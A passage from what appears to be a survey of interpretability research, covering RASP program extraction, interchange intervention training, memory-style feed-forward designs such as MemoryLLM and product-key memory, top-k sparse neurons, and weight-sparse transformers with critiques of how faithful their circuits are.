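|---|---|---|---|---|
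| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Each model here represents one task. The pattern fits an earlier conjecture that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. Huang and colleagues take the method's failures on models that did not generalise as a sign that those models contain no short program. That is plausible, but a failure can also come from the method, which failed on five models that did generalise. It failed on one of these, which checked brackets nested up to three deep, because the model's normalisation could not be made linear, although models for depths of two, four and twelve gave readable programs.

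The 90% threshold is based only on outputs, but each program was made by translating the network exactly and then deleting parts, so it is more closely tied to the weights than a program written to imitate the outputs would be. Of the work on RASP, this is the most informative about ordinary training, at least for models that learn a single formal task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, though it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

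### Training a network to pass the swap test

A researcher can also train a network to implement a chosen causal model. Geiger and colleagues proposed interchange intervention training for this in 2022. It uses the same loss as distributed alignment search, but the researcher fixes the alignment in advance and uses gradient descent to adjust the network's weights.

Network B, for example, gets every sum right, so ordinary training has no errors to correct. But if the researcher requires h₁ to play the role of a + b, each failed swap counts as an error, and training on these errors over many pairs of inputs moves the network towards h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c.

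In one test, Geiger and colleagues used images of four handwritten digits arranged in a square. The top left digit indicates which of the other three the network should name. The simple model has a variable for each digit, so swapping the part of the network assigned to the top left digit should make the network name a digit from a different corner of the same image. The other two tests involved following instructions on a grid and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers report better results in all three tests than with data augmentation or with training the network to predict the intermediate variables as extra outputs.

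This kind of training did not reduce accuracy in these tests, but each training example needs additional runs of the network, and the researcher must already have a correct causal model of the task. A high IIA afterward is not evidence of what ordinary training would have produced. Fixing the map before training does avoid one weakness of searching for an alignment, because a fixed map can't carry out part of the algorithm itself.

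The technique has also improved the compiled test cases. In 2024 Gupta and colleagues trained transformers to follow compiled programs, using a stricter version of the technique that also penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. Sun and Toneva describe the weights of such models as distributed like those that gradient descent produces, so these models are a harder test for an interpretability method than Tracr's output.

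### Feed-forward layers that see only one token

The key-value reading of ordinary feed-forward layers has a practical difficulty: the vector that a key matches is a mixture of everything earlier layers have written. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, removed the mixture. In their design, which comes from Apple, every feed-forward layer receives the current token's original embedding x₀ in place of the residual stream x:

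```
ordinary layer:  x_next = x + Attn(x) + FF(x + Attn(x))
MemoryLLM:       x_next = x + Attn(x) + FF(x₀)
```

A key in this model responds only to the current token. The vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a researcher can list a neuron's coefficient for every possible input. In the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied, annotators saw 25 inputs per key out of millions. The full list also removes much of the difficulty with gated layers, because it shows which tokens give a neuron a positive coefficient and which give it a negative one.

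The restriction rules out some of what ordinary layers do. "Press" gets one entry whether it refers to newspapers or buttons. The feed-forward layers also add the same vectors for "Jordan" after "Michael" as they do in a sentence about the Middle East, so they can't look up a fact from a full name the way Pythia's early layers do. Attention would have to do the lookup instead.

Jaiswal and colleagues grouped tokens by their coefficients in the first layer and found clusters of punctuation marks, personal names and places. Some clustering was to be expected, because similar tokens already tend to have similar embeddings and the layer computes its coefficients directly from those. The researchers also halved the output of every feed-forward layer. Accuracy fell from 52% to 32% on easy science questions, but only from 70% to 68% on questions about everyday physical tasks. They conclude that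 these layers matter more for recalling facts than for reasoning. Two of their four reasoning tests can't support this conclusion, because the intact model scored 52% on one where guessing gives 50%, and 62% on another where always answering yes does about as well.

The cost in accuracy is moderate. Perplexity on web text, where lower is better, was as follows after training on 50 billion tokens:

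| Model | Total parameters | Parameters in use after precomputing | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 737 million | 737 million | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 737 million | 245 million | 22.1 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208 million | 402 million | 20.9 |
| Ordinary | 265 million | 265 million | 23.2 |

The third column is smaller for MemoryLLM because its feed-forward layers don't need to run during generation. Their outputs for every token can be computed once and stored, which cut the time per generated token from 21.5 to 14.4 milliseconds in the largest model. The saving comes partly from using more storage, since that model's table holds about 6.3 billion numbers and replaces about 0.8 billion weights.

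In a second version, the researchers gave three-eighths of the feed-forward parameters back to a part that reads the residual stream. At the largest size, this nearly closed the gap with the ordinary model. So a transformer can do without context in most of its feed-forward parameters. These results don't show how much ordinary feed-forward layers use the context they receive.

### Memory with explicit addresses

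Other designs keep the context and make the memory more explicit. Product-key memory, which Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019, lets a model choose a few entries from a very large set of keys and values. The model splits its query in two and compares each half with a separate list of half-keys. With 1,000 half-keys in each list, 2,000 comparisons cover a million combinations. A combination's score is the sum of its two halves' scores, so the best 32 combinations must come from the best 32 half-keys in each list, and the model can find them without scoring all million.

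In 2024, researchers at Meta scaled memory layers up to 128 billion parameters. They reported that models with these layers did better on factual questions than dense models trained with more than twice the compute. Memory layers are easier to inspect than ordinary ones because only a few entries are active at a time. But the keys are still learned vectors, matched to a query computed from the context, so researchers still have to work out what each entry responds to.

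In a table indexed by the last two or three tokens, anyone can see which tokens select an entry. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Forking*, studied the effect of such tables on a small eight-layer model trained on the same text several times. Training loss kept falling, but loss on new text stopped improving or rose, and the gap between them jumped at the start of each repetition. The gap was largest for rare token combinations. It was much smaller in the same model without tables, and it shrank as the amount of training text grew, so it should be smaller in a large model that sees its text only once.

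In an experiment that bears on how literally to take the word "memory", Yu and colleagues left out the prediction loss for a random 2% of three-token contexts from the second pass onwards. In the model with a table, the gap for those contexts then grew by only 0.007, compared with about 1.0 for contexts that stayed in training, so the model was learning each context almost separately. In the model without a table, the probability of continuations that had followed the excluded contexts in training still rose from 0.22 to 0.39, because the model was learning from other contexts. Ordinary layers evidently share what they learn between contexts much more than a table does.

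### Eight neurons at a time

Methods that replace neurons with sparse features assume that a layer's output is a sum of a few meaningful vectors. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a model for which this is true. They trained the five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and sets all but the eight most active to zero.

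The model's neurons scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, compared with 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.5 for guessing. One neuron fires on loud noises, and another on the moral at the end of a story. However, the model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model to match its text prediction.

Because the neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues could test how well a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder recover their value vectors. They gave each method the correct number of units and the correct number active at once. The best match for each true value vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the autoencoder. This supports using transcoders, but even under these favourable conditions many of the recovered vectors were only rough matches. Real layers are probably harder to analyse, because nobody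 knows how many units to look for or whether such units exist.

When an ordinary, narrower layer was trained to imitate the sparse one, each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the original neurons. This is superposition in a case where the true features are known, and it shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons. However, the narrow layer was copying a layer with clean units, and ordinary training provides no such layer to copy.

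### Transformers with almost no connections

A neuron that fires for one reason can still be hard to follow if it connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited these connections by setting all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. They tightened the limit gradually until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. At most points in the network, the models also keep only a quarter of their activations. The models were trained at OpenAI on Python code and usually have eight layers.

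To measure how readable the models were, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts (the circuit) that still did it well when every other part was fixed at its average activation. The sparse models' circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

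The circuit for closing strings has nine connections and is described down to the individual weight. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head performs retrieval by address, using the first neuron as its key and the second as its value to find the opening mark and copy its type to the end.

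The circuit for closing nested lists is less tidy, and the published account leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold to decide between "]" and "]]". Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. The model should therefore close a long nested list with "]" by mistake, and stray brackets in a comment should make it close a flat list with "]]". Gao and colleagues found both errors when they tested the complete model. Few descriptions of language models have predicted errors on new inputs this specifically.

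### Whether the small circuits are faithful

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but several tests suggested that the search was finding circuits the models don't use.

The clearest test used a nonsensical task, in which the circuit had to continue a phrase such as "when Leo ran" with "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. No model would have learned this, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did it with more than 95% accuracy. For the real task, choosing "he" or "she", the circuit needed about 10 parts.

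In another test, the task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. All the examples used in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed by picking the opposite of the second name's gender. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the circuits did, and they gave the right answer almost no probability when the genders matched. Some parts changed their function once the rest of the model was removed. In the circuit, one part responded to whether a sentence was a question, which it didn't do in the complete model.

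A reader of the post suggested that this happens because a search with thousands of parts to delete can pick a set of deletions whose errors cancel out to give the right answer. The reader proposed deleting random or deliberately awkward subsets instead, since a faithful circuit should still work after those deletions too.

Drori blames the search rather than sparse training, and the criticism doesn't fully apply to the work of Gao and colleagues. Drori replaced deleted parts with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori thinks using averages may have given larger but more faithful circuits. The predictions about bracket counting also held in the complete model. But the one-sixteenth figure depends on the search, so it needs to be measured again with a better search. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their ablations are an imperfect test and that full confidence would require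 something like causal scrubbing.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without choosing a task. They deleted one feed-forward weight at a time, recorded where in a large body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. One weight, for example, mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted". On new text, a rule had to account for at least 75% of the effect of deleting the weight, while applying to no more than half of all positions. If deleting a weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it only where the rule applies removes 0.009 of that increase, and restoring it only elsewhere removes 0.001, then the rule accounts for 90% of the effect.

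In the code model from OpenAI, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights met this standard, as did 9.6% in a sparse story model. The figure was 1.5% for an ordinary model with the same design as the story model, and 0.4% for a small Pythia model. Sparse training therefore makes single weights more readable, even without a search for circuits. But most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule, and a rule specifies when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight does there.

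### Linking sparse models to ordinary ones

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They don't expect such models to match the most capable models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both ability and readability, but Barez and colleagues say it is still difficult to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Later studies have used less strict limits on nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million parameters to predict steps in mathematical proofs, and removes at most 90% of the weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says that having to train a new model is a downside,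 but the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

To explain existing models, the OpenAI team trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and feed-forward layer. The team also trained the pair to give the ordinary model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

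The researchers then picked a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, changed its value from double to single, and translated the change through the bridge. The ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. Changing a second channel, for lines of code that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model show that the ordinary model responds to the translated direction, but not that it computes the type of quotation mark with the same few connections.

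The bracket experiment gives more direct evidence about ordinary training. Ordinary, unbridged models of similar ability also failed when a nested list was made very long. Averaging over the context would explain this failure, but another way of counting brackets could also fail on long lists.
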